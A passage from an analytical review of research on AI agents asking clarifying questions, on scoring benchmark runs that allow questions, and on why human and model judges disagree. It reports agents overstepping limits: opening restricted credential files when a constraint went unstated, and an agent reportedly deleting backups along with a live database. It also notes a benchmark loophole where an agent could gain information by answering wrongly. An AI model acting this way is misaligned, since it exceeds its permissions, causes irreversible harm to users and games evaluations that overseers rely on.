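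If a model can recognise missing information but overlooks it while working on a task, it may help to have one agent look for gaps and another do the work. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested this division with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems. The two-part system solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent, and asked few questions about the simple ones. Some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

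*CONTRA* (2026), a later comparison, reported less favourable results. It tested several methods on coding tasks with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and allowed each method five questions. The separate detector from *Ask or Assume?* often missed necessary questions, as did simply telling the model that it could ask. CONTRA's own method, which generates many candidate questions and then filters them, struck the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding needless ones with all four models.

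### Asking something the user can answer

In another part of *Ambig-SWE*, the prompt required models to ask questions. Llama asked vague ones, such as whether there were any workarounds, and the simulated user often had no answer. DeepSeek asked about details of the code that the person reporting a bug wouldn't know. The two Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 got nearly as much new information from an average of four questions as Qwen got from six.

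Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, examined more closely which questions help. They removed whole categories of information, such as error messages or the expected behaviour, from reports of software problems, and let a model ask questions before a separate coding agent started work. A question counted as answerable if the original report contained the answer, which it usually does for "Which Python version?" but usually doesn't for "What is the middleware execution order?"

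As the number of questions rose, success levelled off and a smaller share of the questions were answerable. This fits what Pu and colleagues found when agents could choose whether to ask. The next table shows the results on 250 problems. CLARITI is a small model the researchers trained to ask about the information that seemed to matter most.

| Who asked the questions | Problems solved | Average number of questions |
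|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI solved three more problems than GPT-5, so the two are effectively tied, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. Only about 37% of each model's questions were answerable.

The researchers also trained a version without the reward for answerable questions, and it solved only 24.4% of the problems. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. That may be true, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 nano did much better with the same 34%, so something else probably changed as well.

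Noticing a gap and asking a good question are separate skills in search agents too. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiscoBench, a set of 211 mostly Chinese, multi-step research questions. Up to three steps in each are unclear, for example because a description fits two people or a ranking depends on an unstated criterion. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 clarifying questions per task, but about 90% of them got it past the unclear step. MiniMax-M2.7 asked nearly nine times as often, but only 61% of its questions worked. Qwen's figure is based on about 15 questions, and the model may have asked only in the most obvious cases.

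A prompt that warned agents about possible ambiguity made them much better at spotting it, but their average accuracy on the full questions rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. With the warning, Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions but did slightly worse overall.

### Using the answer

Asking helps when the agent needs the missing information. On DiscoBench's unclear steps, agents were right 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked, 56.5% when they guessed straight away, and 51.9% when they searched repeatedly before guessing. Tao and colleagues see the repeated searching as a major failure, because an agent that keeps finding several candidates has good reason to ask.

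Agents probably search longest on the hardest steps, so these figures don't show that extra searching does harm. They also come from tests with a cooperative simulated user who always had a clue that would resolve the uncertainty.

In *Ambig-SWE*, requiring models to ask questions improved every model's results, by as much as 74% in relative terms, but none did as well as with the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 solved up to 80% as many problems as they did with the full report, while Llama solved 54% as many.

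The more capable Sonnet 4 reached only 61%. After asking, it solved about as many problems as Sonnet 3.5 (41.8% versus 39.6%), although it was much better when it had the full report. It also had less to gain from asking, because it made up for missing details by exploring the code and trying several fixes.

Qwen 3 Coder sometimes failed to use what the user told it. After learning which files needed changing, it would still search the code for them. It solved 40% of the problems when it had been told the file locations and 48% when it hadn't, but this may be because it asked for locations mainly on harder problems.

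Skill at using a user's answers is hard to separate from general ability. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku got almost the same amount of information from the user, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the problems and Haiku 26.8%. The researchers take this as evidence that using answers matters as much as getting them. But each model came about equally close to its own score when given full reports, so Haiku may just be a weaker programmer.

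### How often agents ask in practice

All of these experiments use simulated users. The best evidence from real use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

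Only 13% of the model's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It stopped more often to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to collect diagnostic information or test results (21%). Another 12% of stops were to ask for passwords or other access, and 11% were to get approval before acting.

The most common reason people interrupted Claude Code (32%) was to supply missing technical context or to correct it. A well-timed question might have prevented some of these interruptions, but others must have been to correct plain mistakes.

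Anthropic warns against reading too much into these results. A Claude model did the classifying, and Claude Code may have stopped at the wrong moments or asked needless questions. Nobody checked what would have happened if it had kept going.

An agent also has a much stronger reason to ask before a long run than before a short one. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, so the user can often spot and correct a wrong guess almost at once. By early January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns lasted over 45 minutes.

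### Training models to ask

Training can teach a model when to ask and what to ask, at least for short questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes a method called CIGAsk, which adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct answer.

To teach the model when to ask, training gives it a reward of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and a penalty of 0.3 for failing to. The model also gets a penalty of 0.3 for asking about a clear question, but no bonus for answering one directly.

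To teach it what to ask, they measure how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and without it, and the reward is proportional to:

ln P(correct answer, with the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without it)

In a hypothetical example, if a reply raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain is ln 1.8, or about 0.59 nats. The gain is zero if the reply only repeats the original question.

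In one test question, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that had only been prompted to ask questions requested more context, learned nothing, and gave the wrong amount. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the right amount.

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tested it on 1,952 questions about financial tables. After ordinary training on example conversations, the model scored 0.58 out of 1 on its answers and never asked for clarification. With CIGAsk, it scored 0.80 and asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions. Without the reward for when to ask, it did so on only 17% of them. Without the reward for useful replies, it still asked on 76%, but its answers after asking were worse.

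It also asked about 26% of the clear questions, which is worse than it sounds. Only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test has the same proportion, about 61% of the model's questions were needless:

(0.84 × 0.26) / (0.84 × 0.26 + 0.16 × 0.87) ≈ 0.61

A larger penalty for needless questions might reduce this, but the model would probably miss more necessary ones. The method also needs training questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear. Li and colleagues tested it only on small models with cooperative simulated users.

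The gains in longer agent tasks have been smaller. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* trained a small model to step in with questions during τ-bench conversations. Before training, the small model stepped in 4.2 times per task, and the agent's success rate was 14.9%, slightly below the 15.4% it reached without the small model. After training on a similar information reward, the small model stepped in 1.3 times per task, and the agent's success rate rose to 17.8%.

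When the researchers rewarded questions that a language model judged to be good, success fell to 13.2%. This is weak evidence that a polished question can be useless, though the idea is plausible. The whole decline came from 50 airline tasks and amounts to about three of them.

### Alternatives to asking

Instead of asking, an agent that isn't sure what the manager wants can state its assumption and carry on, cover several readings of the request, or choose an action that is easy to undo. *Ambig-SWE* and DiscoBench compare asking with guessing or searching more, so their results can't show whether stating an assumption would have worked as well.

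The two constructed cases help here. Suppose that asking costs 0.1, that redoing the summary costs 0.2, and that the manager always notices a stated assumption. A page that covers both readings scores 0.8, as before. The average scores are then:

| What the agent does | Complaints summary | Deleting records |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses without saying so | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Asks first | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Guesses and states its assumption | 0.94 | 0.10 |
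| Covers both readings | 0.80 | Not possible |

Stating the assumption is best for the summary because the manager needs a correction only 30% of the time but would have to answer a question every time. A line at the top such as "Figures only; I can add individual cases" is enough. Stating the assumption is useless for the deletion because the manager finds out too late.

The assumption has to be stated where the manager will see it. If they notice it only half the time, the score for the summary falls to 0.82, and asking is better. Asking is also better if the manager won't open the summary until the meeting, when there is no time to redo it.

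Covering several readings of a request works well when each answer is short. Someone who asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* is better off with one line naming both actors than with a question about which film they meant. When the work is longer, a full version for each reading would waste the manager's time, but the agent can show a few lines of each and let the manager choose. That still asks the manager a question, but an easy one. This works poorly when there are many readings, because the manager then has to sort through them.

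A wrong guess does less harm when the action is reversible. If the agent archives the old records instead of deleting them, and having to restore wrongly archived records lowers the score by 0.2, then guessing and saying so scores 0.94 in this case too. While it waits for an answer, the agent can also do the work that every reading of the instruction requires, such as removing duplicate complaints.

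This option should be available for most work. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But the total includes many trivial actions, and a single irreversible action can do more damage than all the rest. Even when an agent can undo an action, it may not be able to undo the effects, for example if a director has already quoted the wrong figure to the board.

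The agent also has to be right that it can undo the action. At PocketOS, the agent reportedly deleted the backups along with the live database. Before relying on a backup, an agent should check that it exists and that the planned action won't affect it. If it can't check, it should ask.

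## Scoring runs in which the model may ask questions

Suppose an evaluator gives the complaints request to two agents. One guesses that the manager wants figures and finishes the page. The other asks whether the manager wants figures or cases, and waits. If nobody replies, the second agent hands in nothing and fails, although its question was sensible. If somebody replies, the second agent has information that the first lacked, so a higher score doesn't show that it is better at the work.

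Letting agents ask a simulated user questions can change which one scores higher. On the software repair tasks that Pu and colleagues altered, GPT-5.2 scored 69% without a simulated user and 91% with one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 79% in both cases.

Before comparing agents, an evaluator has to decide who answers questions, what they may reveal, whether and how much to penalize each question, and whether an agent that stops to ask can be scored as correct.

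### Who answers, and what they may reveal

Every agent should get its answers from the same source. A simulated user can handle almost any question but may answer it differently in different runs. A fixed script is more consistent but can't answer questions its writers didn't foresee. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, tested coding agents with a script that pairs topics with answers, so an agent that asks how to order a list is always told to use descending order.

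The answerer should also reveal only what the agent asked about, and small changes to the answerer can change scores a lot. When Dai and colleagues gave their simulated user a fixed intent instead of one that develops during the conversation, GPT-5.4's score rose from about 1.0 to 1.22, on a scale with a maximum just under 1.5.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) caps the number of questions per run, but in one setting the simulated user can correct a wrong answer and let the agent try again. An agent that never asks can then get the missing information by answering wrongly and being corrected. The evaluator should count a correction as a use of the user's time, just like a question.

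An evaluator can separate skill at asking questions from skill at the work by giving the answers one agent obtained to another agent that didn't ask. If the second agent then does as well as the first, its weakness is in asking questions.

### What a question costs

Take a constructed case. Agent A never asks and completes 50 of 100 tasks. Agent B asks one question per task and completes 62. If each question costs c, measured in completed tasks, the scores are:

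A = 50

B = 62 − 100c

B ranks higher only if c is less than 0.12. In general, the break-even value of c is the number of extra tasks completed divided by the number of extra questions asked. If B had asked a question on only 40 of the tasks and still completed 62, the break-even value would be 0.30.

The right deduction per question depends on whose time the agent is using, so no benchmark can set one value for everyone. If a completed task saves the manager an hour, 0.12 of a task is about seven minutes, and most questions about a summary take less time than that to answer. If each failure also does harm equal to half a task, A's score falls to 25 and B's to 43 before any deduction for questions, and the break-even deduction rises from 0.12 to 0.18.

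The evaluator should report how uncertain the break-even penalty per question is. If the two sets of results are independent samples, the 95% interval for B's lead runs from about −2 to 26 tasks. The break-even penalty could be as high as 0.26, or B might not be ahead even if questions carried no penalty.

Pu and colleagues instead divide the gain by the number of questions, which can mislead because it favours an agent that asks only the most rewarding question and stops. In the 300 MCP-Atlas runs, Sonnet's 124 questions to the busy executive raised its average checkpoint score by 16.7 points, and its 266 questions to the waiting supervisor raised it by 25.6. The gain per question was higher with the executive, but the 142 extra questions to the supervisor added another 8.9 points. The longer questioning was therefore better if the penalty per question was less than about 0.19 of a task's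 full score.

### Charging by the turn

Dai and colleagues charge for each turn of the conversation in a score called CommitReward:

CommitReward = 1.5 × normalised rank − 0.02 × turns

The normalised rank again runs from 0 (last) to 1 (first). With 15 candidates, each place is worth 1.5/14, or about 0.107, so moving the right candidate up one place offsets the penalty for five more turns. A 15-turn conversation loses only 0.30.

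This penalty is small, but it can still change how assistants rank. An assistant that puts the right product second after one turn scores 1.37, slightly more than the 1.36 for one that puts it first after seven turns.

Something similar happened in the shopping tasks with the vaguest openings. GPT-5.4 scored 0.71 and Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.68, although GPT-5.4 chose the right product 13% of the time and Qwen 32%. GPT-5.4 took at most three turns on average and Qwen at least six. The penalty for those extra turns was at least 0.06, so Qwen would have scored higher without it. Partial credit makes sense if the user sees a ranked list, but much less sense if the assistant buys whatever it ranked first.

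*Ask When It Pays* (2026), which tests agents that have to find a particular object, uses a different kind of penalty. A successful run starts with a score of 1, and each question reduces it by a percentage that depends on the type of question. The researchers fixed these percentages in advance and applied them to every method, so nobody could lower the penalty for the questions their own agent asked most. But a failed run scores zero however many questions the agent asked. In the constructed case, B would stay ahead until each question took 19% off a successful run's score, because the questions in its 38 failed runs would not be penalised, even though the user had to answer them.

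### Scoring the questions themselves

ClarEval scores the agent's questions rather than its finished work. Li and colleagues took 750 clear programming problems and made three unclear versions of each. One left out the goal, another left out technical requirements, and the third replaced a precise term with a vague one. The researchers then tested eleven agents, mostly from 2025.

Their first measure, key question coverage, is the share of the user's hidden intentions that the agent's questions touch on. They intended it to discourage excessive questions, but the formula doesn't penalize them, so an agent that asks about everything gets full marks. Another measure is the average number of turns the agent needs to obtain a missing detail, counting only the details it does obtain. Aider-GPT5 looks more efficient than Claude Opus 4.1 on this measure, averaging 1.58 turns to Opus's 1.90, but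 it obtained only 40% of the missing details, while Opus obtained 93%.

A combined score fixes this by giving each detail 1/log₂(turn + 1) points, which is 1 if the agent obtains it in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. A detail that the agent never obtains gets 0. Opus scores about 0.61 and Aider about 0.29.

The combined score penalises turns, though, and twenty questions in one message take only one turn. GPT5-Coder, which scored highest, tended to group its questions. Qwen2.5-Coder would ask about the type of data, wait for the answer, and only later identify the sort order as missing too. Grouping questions reduces waiting but gives the user more to read at once. In LHAW, compound questions were the most common fault that a model judge found. The same message could therefore raise an agent's score on one benchmark and count against it on the other. An evaluator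 should record both the number of questions and the number of interruptions.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) penalises irrelevant questions directly. Precision is the share of questions that concern a real gap, recall is the share of gaps that the questions resolve, and the score is:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has three gaps. An agent that asks six questions, three of which resolve one gap each, has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. An agent that asks a single good question scores 0.5. F1 works well if the gaps matter equally, but forgetting to ask which records to delete would lower the score no more than forgetting to ask about a font.

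A relevant question may also fail to improve the work. Tao and colleagues separately count how often an agent asks the right question and how often it then gets past the unclear step. *CLEAT* (2026) measures the value of a question by running the task twice from the same point. In one run the agent asks now, and in the other it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking later. The question's value is the difference in results, so nobody has to judge whether the question was good.

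### When stopping is the right result

An agent that isn't sure which records to delete should wait for an answer, even if none comes. If stopping always scores 0, a lucky guess scores higher than a sensible pause. But an agent could get full marks by stopping every time if stopping always scored 1.

The evaluator can instead give credit for stopping to ask only if the missing detail affects which result is right and the agent couldn't have found that detail in the files. The test should also include fully specified tasks, where stopping to ask is a failure. The evaluator should tell every agent whether anyone will reply, so that an agent working alone can do the work that doesn't depend on the answer.

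*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that search for information and write long reports, distinguishes between runs in which the agent asks a question, runs in which it states an assumption and continues, and runs in which it continues without noticing the gap in the instructions. This is better than sorting runs only by whether the agent asked, which would group runs with a stated assumption together with runs where the agent missed the gap.

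### What answers would have added in AM-Bench

AM-Bench, which Huang and colleagues released in October 2026, gives agents no replies and then estimates what replies would have added. Its 48 tasks include writing sales reports, scheduling meetings and repairing software. Each task has a full version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The researchers tested five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and the information it receives). They ran each combination of task version, model and harness three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

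They score completion and compliance separately. Completion means producing the required result through the required steps, and compliance means obeying the task's restrictions. A run succeeds only if it does both. In one task, an agent set up a shared directory correctly but opened two restricted files, so it completed the task without complying. An agent that stopped to ask before changing anything would have complied without completing the task. A single success score would record both runs as failures without distinguishing them.

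The table gives the averages over all 20 pairings of model and harness, in per cent.

| Version of the task | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
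| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

For the last column, Huang and colleagues keep the result of every run in which the agent didn't ask. If it did ask, they replace the result with the average success of the same model and harness on the full version of the same task:

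estimated success = average of [(1 − C) × J + C × F]

Here C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 otherwise, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and F is the average success with full information.

When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs. Replacing the results of those runs turned an average of 76.4% of them from failures into successes and 0.9% from successes into failures. This raised overall success from 12.5% to 36.6%, a gain of about 24 percentage points (0.318 × (0.764 − 0.009)). When a constraint was missing, the corresponding gain among runs with a question was 64.8%, but agents asked in only 4.9% of runs, so overall success rose by 3.2 points.

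These estimates change the ranking of the harnesses. Across the six versions with gaps, agents in the Codex harness succeeded 22.2% of the time and agents in NullClaw 19.9%. NullClaw's agents asked in 26.6% of runs and Codex's in 10.7%, so the lack of replies hurt NullClaw more. With answers, the estimated success rate is 36.0% for NullClaw and 29.6% for Codex.

The ranking of the models stays the same in the estimates. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best with full information but still come fourth and fifth of the five when there are gaps, so unanswered questions don't explain their low ranking.

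### Breaking rules that nobody stated

When the request left out a constraint, agents completed slightly more tasks than with full information, but broke a rule in every task they completed. They followed the rules in 98.7% of runs when the request stated them, so they weren't careless about rules in general.

One task, scheduling a meeting with a customer, helps explain the result. The full request forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the description of one tool warns that the packet exposes credentials and isn't needed. The version with the missing constraint removes both warnings. It also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", and an agent that follows this advice fails.

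This is a fault in the reference, because the evaluation penalizes agents for doing what the request invites. A careful human assistant would probably open the packet too. The researchers' instructions for writing these versions allowed such advice, so other tasks may have the same problem. The 0% success rate is therefore poor evidence that agents disregard sensible limits.

In other cases, the agent is at fault even though the request doesn't forbid what it did. For example, a manager could fairly object if an agent opened staff disciplinary files while summarising customer complaints. The evaluator can show practitioners the altered request and tool descriptions, without the original, and ask whether they would take the action. If most would not, the agent should have held back or asked. If most would, the evaluator should record the harm without blaming the agent. An agent that innocently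 opens a packet and finds passwords is at fault once it uses them.

The ambiguous version of the meeting task is harder to judge. Its instructions forbid retrieving clearly secret material but describe the validation packet as something used to complete the submission. The agent can't tell that the packet contains credentials without opening it, but the prohibition is a reason to ask first. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents asked in only 5.8% of runs.

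AM-Bench's strict reference is still useful for measuring harm, but to compare how well agents behave, the evaluator also needs to know what each agent could reasonably have known.

### How far to trust the estimates

The estimates assume that an agent that asks any question learns all the missing information. But an agent that asks how long the meeting should be won't find out that the validation packet is off limits, so even the 3.2% success rate for missing constraints is probably too high. The estimates also assume that the agent then works as well as if it had received the full request at the start. In Ambig-SWE, agents that had to ask questions never did as well as agents with the full report.

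Replacing a run's result also erases the record of any rule the agent broke before it asked. An agent could open the restricted packet, then ask a question, and still receive the average score from the fully specified runs, even though a real answer would come too late to prevent the violation.

Other assumptions could make the estimates too low, since agents might ask more often if they knew that someone would reply. If every agent had asked and learned everything, the same formula would give 76.5% success for every kind of gap, including missing constraints. The estimates therefore depend heavily on how often these agents asked. GPT-5.5 identified the questions in the records and the researchers audited its labels, so counting errors are probably a smaller concern.

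### What to report

A reader needs results under three conditions, together with the burden on the user. For agents A and B, with further constructed numbers, the report might look like this:

| Result on 100 tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed with full information | 80 | 79 |
| Completed with gaps and no answers | 50 | 36 |
| Stopped to ask, with gaps and no answers | 0 | 30 |
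| Completed with gaps and answers | 50 | 62 |
| Questions asked, with gaps and answers | 0 | 100 |
| User's time spent answering | 0 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Needless questions with full information | 0 | 8 |

The agents are about equally capable when they know what the user wants. A is probably the better choice for someone who leaves tasks running overnight, unless a wrong result would do serious damage. Someone who can answer questions gets 12 more completed tasks from B by spending 150 minutes answering them, or 12.5 minutes per additional task.

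The report should also record who answered the questions, what they could reveal, and whether the agents knew that someone would reply. The time spent answering should include the time it takes to get back to other work. The report should give the agent's waiting time separately, because a question that takes a minute to answer can hold up the work until the next morning. If the tasks have rules, it should list completion and compliance in separate rows.

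Evaluators should run each task several times, because an average can hide inconsistency. In AM-Bench, Codex's agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on 36.1% of the tasks with gaps, compared with 28.1% for NullClaw's. But Codex's agents succeeded all three times on 9.7% of those tasks, compared with 12.1% for NullClaw's.

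## Why judges of the same work disagree

τ-bench can score a run by checking a database, but the complaints summary needs a judge, and a second judge will often give a different verdict. If the two read the request differently, a clearer request should bring them closer together. If one of them missed a mistake in the figures, it won't. Several studies have looked for the causes of disagreement in large collections of existing judgments.

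### Ten causes of disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets in which people assessed pairs of chatbot replies, mostly to requests from real users. In MultiPref, four annotators per pair each chose the reply they preferred, across about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators per pair scored both replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, across about 12,000 pairs, so the difference between the two scores shows which reply an annotator preferred.

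The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different replies and at least one of them had a strong preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. After reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, the researchers listed ten causes of divergence. The table shows how often each cause contributed.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
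| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Judges can disagree about a pair for several reasons, so each column adds up to about 160%. An underspecified task contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements, often alongside other causes. In one example, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database). One reply described how robust and scalable the server was, and the other displayed only a command prompt for the user to type into.

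The table probably understates how much disagreement comes from unclear intent. When a user asked about Schrödinger's cat, annotators disagreed about how technical the explanation should be. Zhang and colleagues class this as a matter of style, but the user could have settled it by saying how much physics they knew. Disagreements about length may also come from unclear intent. Someone who asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift might want the 53-word reply or the 356-word one, and the annotators couldn't tell which.

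Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Mistakes did cause only a minority of the disagreements, but the annotators hadn't written the requests, so some may have been guessing what the user would like instead of expressing their own taste. The datasets don't distinguish between the two.

### How a split becomes a confident verdict

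Developers use judgments like these to train a reward model, which learns to score replies as people would. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. A common type of reward model, called Bradley–Terry, turns the scores r of two replies into a probability:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

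Before training a reward model, developers usually reduce the annotators' verdicts on each pair of responses to a majority vote. A 3–1 split and a unanimous vote then both become "A wins", so the training data omits the disagreement. Training on every individual verdict ought to help, because a 3–1 split would then push the model towards a 75% probability that A wins.

Zhang and colleagues tried both methods, and neither taught the reward models to distinguish pairs of replies that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on combined scores rated the two replies 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed and 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred different replies. The standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 at detecting pairs that divided annotators, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

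Reward models that predicted both the average and the spread of people's ratings were better at detecting disagreement. The best scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, which is still weak, but it lost little accuracy in predicting which reply people preferred. A later method, in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), also predicts a spread, and more often predicts several peaks when people's ratings are divided.

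Language models that act as judges can be just as decisive when people disagree as when they agree. On MultiPref, a model judge that could declare a tie named a winner in 73.8% of the pairs where people disagreed and 73.1% of those where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner a little less often when people disagreed (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%). But in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could answer "unknown" to questions about court opinions, and they were less certain on questions that had split the human annotators.

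Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies to open-ended requests. Scores from reward models and model judges correlated less strongly with the average human rating on the replies that people disagreed about most. Part of this may be a statistical effect, because replies that divide people tend to have middling averages, and correlations are usually lower when the scores lie close together.

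### Lower marks for asking

A decisive judge can also penalise a model for asking what the user meant. Zhang and colleagues used a model judge to score replies to underspecified requests. Replies that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. They also read the 50 requests in the WildBench benchmark that their reward model rated most divisive. Eight were underspecified. In six of those, at least one model asked for clarification, and the reply that asked lost in five of the six.

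Six cases are very few, and the replies in the larger comparison came from three different models, so some of the gap may reflect how well each model writes. Covering several readings can also be the better choice, as it was for the question about the *Jungle Book* snake.

The more serious problem is that the judge scores only one message, so a model that asks a clarifying question gets a low score no matter how good its finished work would have been. Training a model on these scores would teach it to guess what the user wants instead of asking.

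Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive requests from general benchmarks. This would make scores more stable but would also remove many of the requests for which intent matters most. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests keeping both unanimous and split pairs, but separating them before interpreting a judge's errors.

### Physicians and missing context

Evidence from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical conversations, bears more directly on missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. In each, a physician decided whether a model's reply met one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one combination of conversation, reply and criterion.

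For 8,526 of these cases, physicians had agreed in a separate exercise on what kind of uncertainty the conversation contained. For example, a question about a safe dose is missing context if it doesn't give the patient's age.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
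| Neither | 2,730 | 13.2% |

The odds of disagreement were about 2.6 times as high with missing context or ambiguous phrasing (28/72) as with neither (13.2/86.8). Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Perhaps physicians who don't know the answer can still agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty.

Borgohain and Mariathas also report that these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The two results are compatible. Someone who had to predict whether physicians would disagree about a case, knowing nothing about it, would put the chance at 19.2%, the average for all three groups. Knowing the category changes this to 28% or about 13%, which is still a poor basis for predicting any single case. The variance explained is the average squared distance between each group's rate and the overall rate, weighted by the number of cases, as a share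 of the total variance:

0.0052 / (0.192 × 0.808) ≈ 3.4%

Missing context could cause a much larger share of disagreements than this figure suggests. If physicians had disagreed on only 13.2% of the cases in the first group, the total of 1,636 disagreements would have fallen by about 506, or 31%. This is a best-case estimate of what better instructions might achieve, because it assumes that missing context is the whole reason for the difference between the groups.

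Borgohain and Mariathas take the small percentage as a sign that much of the disagreement would remain whatever anyone did. This doesn't follow, because disagreement on a case is a yes-or-no outcome, and even someone who knew the exact chance of disagreement for every case would fail to predict many of the outcomes.

### What the 81.8% contains

The study's main analysis breaks down the variance in whether verdicts were "met" or "not met". Differences in how lenient physicians were account for 2.4% of that variance, and differences in how easy the criteria were to meet account for 15.8%. Other sources account for the remaining 81.8%.

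The 81.8% residual includes both disagreement between physicians and differences in quality that they agreed on. If both physicians pass a good reply and both fail a bad one, their verdicts vary without any disagreement. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the residual comes from these agreed differences. Two physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, and for yes-or-no verdicts the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement makes up about 60% of it. Subtracting disagreement and the variation between criteria leaves roughly 23 of the 81.8 percentage points for differences between replies that the physicians agreed on.

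The 2.4% still means that replacing a few unusually harsh or generous physicians would hardly help. When the researchers removed the votes of seven outliers, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties showed a reliable difference either.

About 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, so a disagreement was usually one physician against another. Two opinions aren't enough to tell whether the profession is evenly divided or one physician holds an unusual view. No physician judged the same case twice, so we also can't tell a lasting difference of opinion from momentary carelessness or indecision. Carelessness or indecision could matter a lot. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same biopsy slides twice agreed with themselves only 53% of the time on a borderline diagnosis.

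*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a model judge gave the same verdict 86% of the time when it repeated a judgment, while different model judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. A good part of the disagreement between two judges may therefore come from each judge's inconsistency.

### Three judges and one written specification

Judges can still disagree when they all have the same detailed rules. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, gave three models an earlier version of OpenAI's full Model Spec and asked whether 5,000 replies from OpenAI models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the replies as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5% and o3 flagged 35.5%.

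On average, two of the judges agreed 72.3% of the time. This sounds better than it is, because judges who flagged replies at random would also agree fairly often. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

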